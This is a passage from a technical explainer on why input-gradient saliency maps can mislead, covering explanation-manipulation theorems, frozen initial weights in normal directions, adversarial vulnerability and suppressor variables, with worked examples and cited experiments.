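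The bank can't remove the gender entry, which is 0.9 in both gradients because the normal vector is zero there. It can only make other entries much larger. It also can't choose the income and tax entries separately, because the single normal vector only lets it push them in opposite directions, and an auditor might ask why paying tax counts so heavily against an applicant. A simpler check would be to switch the gender on real applications and leave the rest unchanged. The altered applications would still lie on the data surface, and every decision would reverse.

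The disguise also makes the classifier much easier to attack. Under the original weights, an attacker needs a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.05 to overturn the man's approval. Under the new weights, overstating his taxes by 0.00095, less than a thousandth of the highest income, is enough. The features that dominate the explanation now also allow the smallest successful perturbation, but neither the explanation nor the attack has much to do with how the bank treats real applicants.

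The trick can still work when the data lie only close to the surface, as they would with real taxes, which don't follow a flat rate exactly. Suppose that taxes deviate from 0.4 times income with a standard deviation of 0.001. Adding 1,000 times the normal vector would then shift a typical score by about 1, enough to reverse some decisions. Adding 10 times the vector would shift it by only about 0.01, and the gradient would be $(0.9, 4.1, -10)$, with gender making up 6% of the total. The less the data vary in a direction, the larger the gradient component that a model can have in that direction for a given loss of accuracy.

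### Curved surfaces

On a curved surface, the normal direction changes from point to point, so adding a single linear term no longer works. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the margin is $x_1$. One can add a term that is zero on the whole circle:

$$\tilde f(x) = x_1 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \left( x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1 \right)$$

On the circle, the gradient of the added term is $\lambda (x_1, x_2)$, which points along the radius and has length $|\lambda|$. At the data point $(0, 1)$, the full gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 5$, $x_2$ ranks first in the saliency map, although the output on the data depends only on $x_1$.

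Theorem 1 of Anders and colleagues extends this to any smooth surface that doesn't cross itself and contains all its limit points. For any smooth function on the surface, and any smoothly varying choice of slopes in the normal directions at each point, some smooth function on the whole input space matches the original on the surface and has the chosen slopes there.

The proof works on one small patch at a time. Around each data point, choose coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_D$ such that the first $d$ run along the surface and the others are zero on it. If $f$ is the original function and $v_i$ are the chosen slopes, define

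$$F(u) = f(u_1, \dots, u_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i(u_1, \dots, u_d) \, u_i$$

Each term in the sum is zero on the surface, because $u_i$ is zero there, but its slope across the surface is $v_i$. The proof then blends the patches with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. The patches all have the same value on the surface, so changes in the weights cancel out and blending leaves the slopes unchanged.

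Anders and colleagues suspected that differential geometers would find the result obvious, and Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, describe it as a variant of a well-known textbook lemma. Its less familiar consequence for explanations is that the training data do not determine most of the numbers in a saliency map, unless the gradient happens to lie along the surface.

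### How close a map can come to a chosen target

Theorem 2 gives a limit on how far the resulting map can be from a chosen target map $h$. Rescale both the original gradient and the target so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then some classifier $\tilde f$ agrees with the original everywhere on the surface and satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x) \right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

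at every point on it. The proof is a matter of counting. In the $d$ tangent directions the gradient can't change, and each squared error is at most 1. In the other $D - d$ directions the gradient matches the target exactly.

For FashionMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues used 30 tangent directions, which makes the bound $30/784$, or about 0.038. Because the bound is on an average over 784 pixels, it would allow 30 of them to be wrong by the full range if all the others were right.

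The bound is also weak for a target that highlights only a few pixels. Suppose the target is 0.5 at 5% of the pixels and 0 everywhere else. A blank map would have a mean squared error of 0.0125, well within the limit, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the target would be visible. In the credit example, with $d = 2$ and $D = 3$, the bound is 0.67, which is too loose to guarantee much. The bank succeeded because it could make the undetermined component arbitrarily large.

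Another problem with the rescaling is that the proof applies the limit of 0.5 to derivatives along coordinates that fit the surface, whereas a saliency map shows derivatives for single pixels. A tangent direction can involve many pixels at once, as when a whole picture gets brighter. If the derivative is 0.5 at each of 784 pixels, the derivative along the unit direction that brightens them all equally is 14. Shrinking it to 0.5 would shrink each pixel's value to about 0.018, and a mean squared error of 0.038 is very large for values of that size.

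Computing the error directly avoids both problems. A manipulator can remove all of the mismatch except its tangent part, so the smallest reachable error is $\|P(g - h)\|_2^2 / D$, where $P$ is the projection onto the tangent directions, $g$ is the original gradient and $h$ is the target. This error depends on how much of the original gradient and the target lies along the surface. The ratio $d/D$ is a good guide to that amount only if neither vector lies disproportionately along the tangent directions.

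Researchers also disagree on $d$. Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, which puts the ratio below 0.02. A later method uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) showed that when very little noise is left, such a model approximately recovers the normal directions, and counting them gives the surface's dimension.

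Estimates from diffusion models are much higher. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and adds that maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind Pope and colleagues used, are severely too low. At 152 dimensions, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to MNIST's 784 pixels is 0.19.

Extra pixels can bring extra dimensions, so the ratio of dimensions to pixels falls more slowly than the pixel count rises. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated about 30 dimensions for MNIST digits shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels and 97 for the full-sized digits, which lowers the ratio from 0.21 to 0.12. Even on the highest of these estimates, about four-fifths of all directions are normal to the surface. Most directions therefore do seem to be normal for MNIST, but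 the very small errors that the theorem seems to guarantee look doubtful.

### Manipulating trained networks

The theorems show that a suitable smooth function exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training would find it. On the circle, for example, the only linear function that equals $x_1$ everywhere is $x_1$ itself, so a linear classifier there has no undetermined component, even though the circle has a normal direction at every point. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they have limits too. Mackey and colleagues, who extend the argument to the internal activations of language models, stress that a trained network's normal component isn't arbitrary, because the network's capacity and the regularising effects of training constrain it.

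Experiments had already shown that manipulation works in large networks. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered three ImageNet classifiers so that their heatmaps became misleading. Some heatmaps highlighted the frame of the picture whatever it contained, and others dropped the pixels that had originally scored highest. Accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy by around 1 point. The manipulation met the researchers' own threshold for success on more than half of 10,000 validation images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, heatmap method and type of manipulation.

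Harder manipulations gave mixed results. Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. This worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 with one heatmap method, but never on more than 4% for DenseNet121. Convincingly fooling SmoothGrad lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so a manipulator has to control far more than the gradient at a single point.

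Heo and colleagues tested whether the new heatmaps reflected a real change in how the altered networks made decisions. On DenseNet121, they disturbed image regions in order of the relevance each heatmap assigned them. The original heatmap predicted which regions mattered about equally well for the original and the altered network, while the new heatmap did worse than a random ordering for both. This indicates that the network's dependence on the image had stayed much the same even though the explanation had changed.

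Most of these heatmaps came from late layers of the network. Anders and colleagues took on a harder task at the pixel level, trying to make the explanation of every image look like the number 42 while keeping the class probabilities unchanged. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the manipulated maps reached a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. This also held on test images. They report that the manipulation changed the output probabilities by a mean squared error of around $10^{-3}$ and accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

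Their detailed figures are less favorable for CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover networks manipulated to fool the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Mean squared error of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
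| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

An error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.09 in a class probability, so on CIFAR-10 the two networks' outputs differ slightly on the data. The experiments only approximate the exact agreement in the theorem, and they come closest on FashionMNIST. When Anders and colleagues projected the maps onto estimated tangent directions, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again. This is some direct evidence that the manipulation used the normal directions, as the theory predicts.

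### Differences between networks that nobody manipulated

Deliberate manipulation can give a network very different gradients, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) studied training without such manipulation in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*.

One theorem about two-class models does not assume that the data lie on a surface, because it only requires two classifiers to give the same labels. The construction starts with any bounded, reasonably smooth function, even one unrelated to the task. In each region where the original classifier gives one label, adding a suitable constant gives this function the right sign without changing its gradient. The resulting classifier has the original's labels and the unrelated function's gradients, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. Anders and colleagues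 also required the scores to match, which leaves less freedom to change the gradients.

Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the saliency maps of pairs of networks on the same test inputs. On German Credit, a small set of loan applications, two networks shared 27% of their five most important features on average, compared with 20% for maps of different applicants from the same network. The overlap between networks was 83% on Adult, a larger census dataset, and 26% on FashionMNIST. Leaving out a single training example also changed the German Credit maps considerably, with an overlap of 49%.

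These differences may not all come from the undetermined component, because the retrained networks also behaved differently on the data. On German Credit, 57% of test applicants got different predictions from at least one pair of networks, so some of the differences between the maps probably reflect differences in the predictions. The FashionMNIST result is harder to explain this way, since only 6% of test images got more than one label, though networks that assign the same label can still give different scores. Overlap among the top five of 784 pixels is also a strict measure, because two maps can highlight the same sleeve and share none of their top five pixels.

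## Why training leaves those components large

A gradient component that the data leave undetermined could be zero, but its actual size depends on how training changes the model's weights. Take a linear model with the margin $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and suppose, as before, that $x_3 = 0$ in every training example. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in many small steps that lower the loss. The step for $w_3$ is proportional to $x_3$, so it is always zero, and $w_3$ keeps its random initial value. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which this happens a frozen subspace.

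### Leftover starting weights in a two-layer network

Melamed and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network, and they calculated how large a gradient it leaves behind. Their network has $D$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the class, and $|N(x)|$ is the margin. Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a random Gaussian number with variance $1/D$, a standard choice. Each output weight $u_i$ is randomly set to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed during training. The data lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, which leaves $\ell = D - d$ directions normal to it.

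The gradient of the output with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ when the neuron is active, meaning $w_i \cdot x$ is positive, and zero when it is inactive. Every training step therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to $w_i$. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to it, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random starting value.

The input gradient at a data point $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ neurons that are active there. Its normal component is the same sum with only the perpendicular parts:

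$$g_N = \sum_{i \text{ active}} u_i \hat w_i$$

The $\hat w_i$ have no effect on the network's output on the data, so they also have no influence on which neurons end up active. The normal component is therefore a sum of $k$ independent random vectors. Each of its $\ell$ entries has variance $k/(mD)$, which gives it a typical length of $\sqrt{k\ell/(mD)}$. Long random vectors seldom stray far from their typical length, and the theorem allows for a factor of $\sqrt 2$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$,

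$$\|g_N\|_2 \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}$$

Suppose the inputs are images of 784 pixels that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, so $\ell = 752$, and half the neurons are active. The bound is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 752 / (2 \times 784)} \approx 0.49$, and the typical length is 0.69. For comparison, Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, roughly estimate the slope along the data. If two inputs are about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ apart and their outputs differ by about 1, the average slope between them is $1/28 \approx 0.036$. If these slopes held over the whole distance, a step of about 2 perpendicular to the data would erase a margin of 1, compared with a step of about 28 along the data.

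The comparison overstates the contrast somewhat, because 0.036 is an average slope along one line, while 0.49 is the length of a gradient over 752 directions. The typical slope in a single normal direction is only $\sqrt{k/(mD)} \approx 0.025$. The normal component is long because it has many small entries, and an attacker can combine their effects by perturbing the input in all of those directions at once.

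### One perturbation for every input

A steep gradient at $x_0$ doesn't guarantee that an attack exists nearby, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues' second theorem therefore constructs an attack explicitly. If the output at $x_0$ is positive, the perturbation is

$$z = \alpha \left( \sum_{u_i < 0} \hat w_i \ - \sum_{u_i > 0} \hat w_i \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets its length. If the output is negative, the sign of $z$ reverses. Each $\hat w_i$ has a squared length of about $\ell/D$, while its overlap with the sum of all the others is only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/D$. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the neuron's own term dominates. Adding $z$ then raises $w_i \cdot x$ for every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers it for every neuron with a positive one, and this pushes the output below zero.

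The line along which $z$ points is the same for every data point. Only its length and sign depend on $x_0$, so one pattern, suitably scaled, can overturn every prediction. Its length is at most

$$\|z\|_2 \ \le\ 8\sqrt{2}\ |N(x_0)| \ \frac{m}{k'} \ \sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}}$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction.

This perturbation, $z$, combines all the neurons, whereas the input gradient at $x_0$ combines only those active there. Melamed and colleagues couldn't use the gradient in the proof because moving along it might switch on inactive neurons. The cosine similarity between $g_N$ and $-z$ is about $\sqrt{k/m}$, or 0.71 with half the neurons active, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. A saliency map at $x_0$ would therefore reflect much, but not all, of this attack.

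The theorem also needs a network that is narrow compared with the number of normal directions:

$$\ell \ \ge\ 32\,(m-1)\,\log(m^2 D)$$

With $D = 784$ and $\ell = 752$, this allows at most three hidden neurons. Even then, if one opposing neuron is active, the theorem only guarantees a perturbation no longer than about 35 times the output. An input with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 28, so the guarantee is almost useless for images of this size.

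It becomes meaningful as the number of inputs grows. Training on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) practically stops once the smallest margin is on the order of $\log^2 D$, while the length of an input grows like $\sqrt D$, which is eventually much faster. Melamed and colleagues regard the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments on far wider networks support that view.

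### Deeper networks and curved data

Both theorems assume a two-layer network, training of only the first layer, and flat data. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) showed in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* that the freezing doesn't need the first two assumptions. With flat data, gradient descent leaves the normal part of every first-layer weight at its starting value in a network of any depth built from the same kind of neuron, even if it trains all the layers.

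They illustrated this with an MNIST network with 98.14% test accuracy. When they altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least, its output for an image of a 2 stayed the same. The output changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

In a deeper network, though, the later layers multiply the frozen weights, and training changes those layers, so the starting weights alone no longer determine the size of the normal component. For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, He and colleagues found that with a single data direction, the normal component grows during training if the overall weight along the data starts out too small, and shrinks if it starts out too large.

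Curved data are harder to analyze because the proof requires some directions in which the training inputs have no component. On the circle in the previous section, the vertical direction is normal to the data at $(0, 1)$ but tangent to them at $(1, 0)$. Points on the circle span the whole plane, so training can change the first-layer weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues left open the question of when a small perturbation perpendicular to a curved surface can change the prediction. Later theorems about clustered data don't answer it, because they assume each cluster is flat.

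### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the normal component is large because of leftover starting weights, starting with smaller weights should shrink it. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the normal component is, with high probability, no longer than $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. The standard choice for 784 inputs is $\beta = 1/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.036$. Starting with weights about 40 times smaller lowers the bound to 0.036, the same as the rough estimate of the slope along the data.

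Weight decay achieves a similar result during training. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each step of size $\eta$ also multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. In the data directions, the rest of the loss pushes back. In the normal directions nothing does, and after $T$ steps the leftover weights have shrunk to

$$\hat w_i^{(T)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \, \hat w_i^{(0)}$$

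Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, so that each step multiplies the leftover by 0.9999. After 1,000 steps, 90% of it remains, and the typical normal component in the 784-pixel example has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. After 50,000 steps, 0.7% remains and the component is about 0.005. These figures quantify the constraint that Mackey and colleagues attribute to regularisation. A network trained briefly, or with very weak decay, keeps nearly all of its leftover.

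Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on tiny datasets where the decision boundary is visible. In one test, they trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on seven points along a line in a plane. With default settings, the boundary was very close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved it much further away. They trained both layers in these tests, and a five-layer network behaved similarly.

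A larger experiment used three-layer networks and two datasets with 784 inputs. One contained random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. The researchers divided the starting weights of the first layer by various factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 random points with a many-step gradient attack. One version of the attack could move points only within the data subspace, another only perpendicular to it, and a third in any direction.

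With smaller starting weights, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but the attack within the data subspace needed almost the same size as before. This is good evidence that the unrestricted attack had been exploiting leftover weights, since a change that affects only those weights also weakened that attack. However, the projection removed all variation along 752 directions of the MNIST data, so the experiment confirms the mechanism in trained networks but does not measure how much it contributes on ordinary data.

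### Networks that start from different random weights

The leftover is random, so two networks with different starting weights should have different leftovers. Melamed and Caruana proved this for the same two-layer setting. If two networks train on the same data from separate random starts, a fixed share of directions is normal, and a fixed share of neurons is active, then with high probability the cosine similarity between their normal components at the same input is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

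The reason is that each normal component is a sum of frozen random vectors, and independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For $\ell = 752$, the typical similarity is about 0.04. Melamed and Caruana also examined film reviews that a text classifier receives as 32,000 numbers each. About 6,000 directions capture essentially all of the variation, which leaves 26,000 and a similarity of about 0.006. (Some of those directions are only the padding that fills short reviews up to a standard length.)

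The theorem doesn't cover the tangent components, but these should be similar in two networks that fit the same data well. Suppose they were identical and made up 10% of each gradient's squared length. The full gradients would still have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and their saliency maps could look unrelated. This may explain some of the disagreement that Black and colleagues found between retrained networks. Such disagreement can also be used to detect the leftover components, and Melamed and Caruana use it this way to choose the words in their explanations of text classifiers.

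### Directions in which the data vary only a little

Real data varies slightly in most directions, such as those that together account for the last 5% of the variance in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training does change the weight in such a direction, but gradient descent takes a long time to learn it, and noise in the data can make it large.

Linear regression shows the effect of noise most simply. Suppose a feature has standard deviation $s$ and is uncorrelated with the others, the labels contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $n$ training examples. The standard error of the feature's fitted weight is

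$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the weight on a feature with $s = 1$ has a standard error of 0.01. The weight on a feature with $s = 0.001$ has a standard error of 10, so it can easily come out as 10 even if the feature has no real effect. This hardly affects predictions on the data, because the error in either weight typically changes a prediction by only about 0.01.

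He and colleagues derived the same $1/(s\sqrt n)$ scaling for noiseless labels that depend nonlinearly on the data directions. A linear model can't fit these labels exactly, and its errors act like noise. To keep the unwanted weight from growing as $s$ shrinks, the number of examples has to grow like $1/s^2$. In their experiments, nonlinear networks needed many more examples than linear ones to keep the slope in the normal directions small.

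Those results describe the weights that fit the data best, which training may take a very long time to reach. Advani and Saxe solved the whole course of gradient descent for a linear model. If $w^*$ is the true weight of the feature and $w(0)$ its starting value, then after training for a time $t$ (in suitable units)

$$w(t) - w^* = \big(w(0) - w^*\big)\, e^{-n s^2 t} + \frac{\epsilon}{s\sqrt n} \left( 1 - e^{-n s^2 t} \right)$$

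where $\epsilon$ is a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is the error that the model picks up from noise. Both change at a rate proportional to $s^2$, so a feature that varies 100 times less takes 10,000 times as long to learn. At $s = 0$ the weight never moves, as in the frozen subspace.

The table applies the formula with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, and stops training at $t = 0.1$.

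| Standard deviation $s$ | Starting error that remains | Typical noise error when training stops | Typical noise error if training never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 10 |

Stopping early prevents the very large noise errors in the last column, but it also leaves the random starting weights in place. In the flattest directions, the weight is almost entirely its random starting value, while noise matters most in directions that training has only just had time to learn.

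Slow learning can also leave a useful weight too small. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, so a perfect classifier also needs to use the beak. In their analysis of logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, learning the low-variance feature takes longer by a factor equal to the ratio of the two variances. Before then, the classifier may get every example right, but its boundary passes closer to the data than it needs to.

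If so, training for much longer should make networks more robust even after test accuracy has stopped improving. Haldar and colleagues found this on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. A second-order method, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat, sped up the improvement. After 1,000 passes through the data, MNIST networks resisted about 80% of ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, compared with 3.5% in earlier work on ordinary training. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside the network, did not become more robust.

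These figures are surprisingly high and may reflect a failed attack rather than real robustness. After very long training, the logits can be so far apart that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to exactly zero, which stops the attack even if an adversarial example is nearby. Attacking the margin instead of the loss would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

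Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover starting weights can't be the main reason for adversarial examples. Under the logistic loss, a network that already classifies its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by increasing its weights. The leftover weights stay the same size while the weights along the data grow without limit, so after endless training the leftover weights would be negligible by comparison. On this view, the effect that Melamed and colleagues proved comes from stopping early and starting with large weights. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training always stops early, so the effect remains relevant in practice.

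Their own theory includes a source of normal components that would remain however long the network trained. They assume that the data form several clusters, each of which is nearly flat, varies in only $d$ directions, and has its own small random offset in the full $D$-dimensional space. The offsets help to tell the clusters apart, so the network learns them, and its weights acquire a normal part that doesn't depend on their initial values. This part reflects a real difference between the clusters, even though no single cluster varies in that direction.

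For two-layer networks in the limit of infinite training, Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs when moving an input perpendicular to the clusters. As the gap $D - d$ grows, the bound on the perturbation's ℓ2 size falls and then levels off, while the bound on its ℓ∞ size falls to zero. For attacks along the clusters, the ℓ∞ bound doesn't fall to zero.

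In simulations with $d = 100$, the share of each unrestricted attack that lay along the data shrank as $D$ increased. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, unlike in Melamed and colleagues' experiments. This difference makes sense because data in a single flat subspace have no offsets for a network to learn.

Haldar and colleagues then widened the gap in real images by adding a uniform grey border to MNIST digits. A border 3 pixels wide raises the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156 and adds no information. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to attack, and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool them levelled off, as the theory predicts.

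But the border is the same in every image, so it contains no offsets between clusters either. The networks were also convolutional, so they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The border therefore gets weights that the networks learned from the digits, and neither frozen starting weights nor cluster offsets describe this case exactly. A feature that never varies can have a large gradient because the network applies the same weights to it as to features that vary.

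The researchers also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels per side, the number of inputs rose 25-fold, while one estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 21 to 23. Accuracy was about 99% throughout, but the networks were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at higher resolutions. This result fits the dimension-gap theory, but also Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' simpler account, in which the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with the number of inputs whether or not the extra directions are normal to the data.

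## Telling genuine sensitivity from an off-manifold artefact

A large entry in the input gradient can come from weights left over from initialization, noisy labels or useful patterns in the data, and a saliency map doesn't show which. Whether the map is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know.

An engineer may want to know whether the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. The gradient gives the exact rate of change, whether or not the altered input resembles real data, and an attacker needs only that. A loan officer may want to know whether the differences between real applicants change the output, which only the gradient's tangent component describes. A scientist may want to know whether the feature carries information about the label. Neither the tangent nor the normal component shows this, because both describe only how the model's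 output changes.

### A criterion for artefacts

A feature's relevance is an off-manifold artefact if another model can give the same outputs on the data without depending on that feature. Girth is relevant in the fish classifier with margin $2x_1 - x_2$, but the margin $1.5x_1$ equals $2x_1 - x_2$ for every fish in the data and does not depend on girth. The margin $3x_2$ is also equal for these fish, and it does not depend on length. Any model with the same outputs must depend on length or girth, because the margin has to differ between large and small fish. When features vary together, one therefore has to apply the criterion to the whole group. Length and girth are relevant as a pair, but the data do not determine how to divide the relevance between them.

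The two models must give the same outputs, not just the same labels. Black and colleagues proved that models can give the same labels and have almost any gradients, so if matching labels were enough, nearly all relevance would count as an artefact.

The table applies the criterion to a feature $x_2$ in four small models.

| Case | Data | Output | Can the relevance of $x_2$ vanish? | Does $x_2$ carry information about the label? |
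|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pixel | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_1 + 3x_2$ | Yes | No |
| Duplicated feature | $x_2 = x_1$ | $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | Yes, if the weight on $x_1$ changes too | Yes, as much as $x_1$ |
| Suppressor variable | $x_1 = y + n$, $x_2 = n$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | No | No |
| Faint pattern | $x_2$ averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other | $x_1 + 40x_2$ | No | Yes |

All four combinations of the last two columns occur, so a feature can be informative while its relevance is an artefact, or uninformative while its relevance is genuine. An attacker can exploit $x_2$ in every case, because its gradient entry is never zero.

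The constant pixel is the simplest case, since the output $x_1$ would fit the data equally well. With the duplicated feature, the output is $2x_1$ on all the data. The gradient is $(5, -3)$, but a model with the gradient $(2, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, which is the tangent component, would give the same outputs on the data. The gradient $(2, 0)$ assigns the second copy no relevance, even though that copy predicts the label as well as the first. So a blank pixel on a saliency map isn't evidence that the pixel is uninformative.

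The artefact also helps an attacker. At the point $(1, 1)$, an attacker who changes both copies equally must move the input a distance of 1.41 to bring the output to zero, but one who follows the gradient needs to move it only 0.34.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. Suppose one channel records a brain signal $y$ mixed with a heartbeat $n$, and another records only the heartbeat. Then $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, and subtracting one from the other recovers the signal perfectly:

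$$x_1 - x_2 = y$$

Both channels get weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the brain signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because a model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and using both channels raises this to 0.92. They point out that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

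If $y$ varies continuously, the points $(y + n,\ n)$ fill the plane. Every smooth model that outputs $y$ for all of them has the gradient $(1, -1)$, so the relevance of $x_2$ is not an artefact, even though $x_2$ carries no information about $y$.

The case is less clear-cut if $y$ can only be 1 or −1. The data then form two parallel lines in the direction $(1, 1)$, and the gradient $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to both. A linear model still needs these weights, but a nonlinear one doesn't. With $s = x_1 - x_2$, the function $(3s - s^3)/2$ matches the linear model's outputs on both lines but has a gradient of zero there. Its saliency maps would be blank for every data point, but an attacker could still succeed because the lines are only 1.41 apart, so any boundary between them has to come within 0.71 of at least one of them. Fitting the data requires the output to change somewhere between the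 classes, but it doesn't determine the slope at the data points.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version with Gaussian noise in both channels, where the data fill the plane even with two classes. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

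With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.1$, the suppressor has eight times the weight of the informative feature. The suppressor's gradient is large even though it varies very little, because cancelling strong noise with a weak copy of that noise requires a large weight.

Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between the channel and the model's output to find out which channels contain the signal. In the heartbeat example, this covariance is the variance of $y$ for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. The method is designed for linear models. It would also be a poor guide to security, because it assigns zero to $x_2$, which accounts for half of an ℓ∞ attack.

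A real change in the heartbeat alters both channels equally, so it leaves the output $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make this point about a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The gradient entry for $x_2$ measures how the output responds to a change in that channel alone, which might come from a faulty electrode or an attacker.

They list many attribution methods that assign importance to suppressors, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. They argue that these methods can't reliably support scientific discovery or show whether a model is fair. A high score for gender might mean that the model relies on it directly, as the imaginary bank's did, or that the model is removing gender's influence from another feature. Age could be a suppressor in a medical model if it is unrelated to a disease but affects normal blood pressure,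 which is related to the disease. Nobody knows how common the problem is, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls its practical effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial attacks can exploit patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ of the input. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse the correlation:

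$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,\phi(x + \delta)\Big] < 0$$

Their theoretical model shows why such a feature gets a large gradient. The two classes are Gaussian, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier is linear with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so if the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance.

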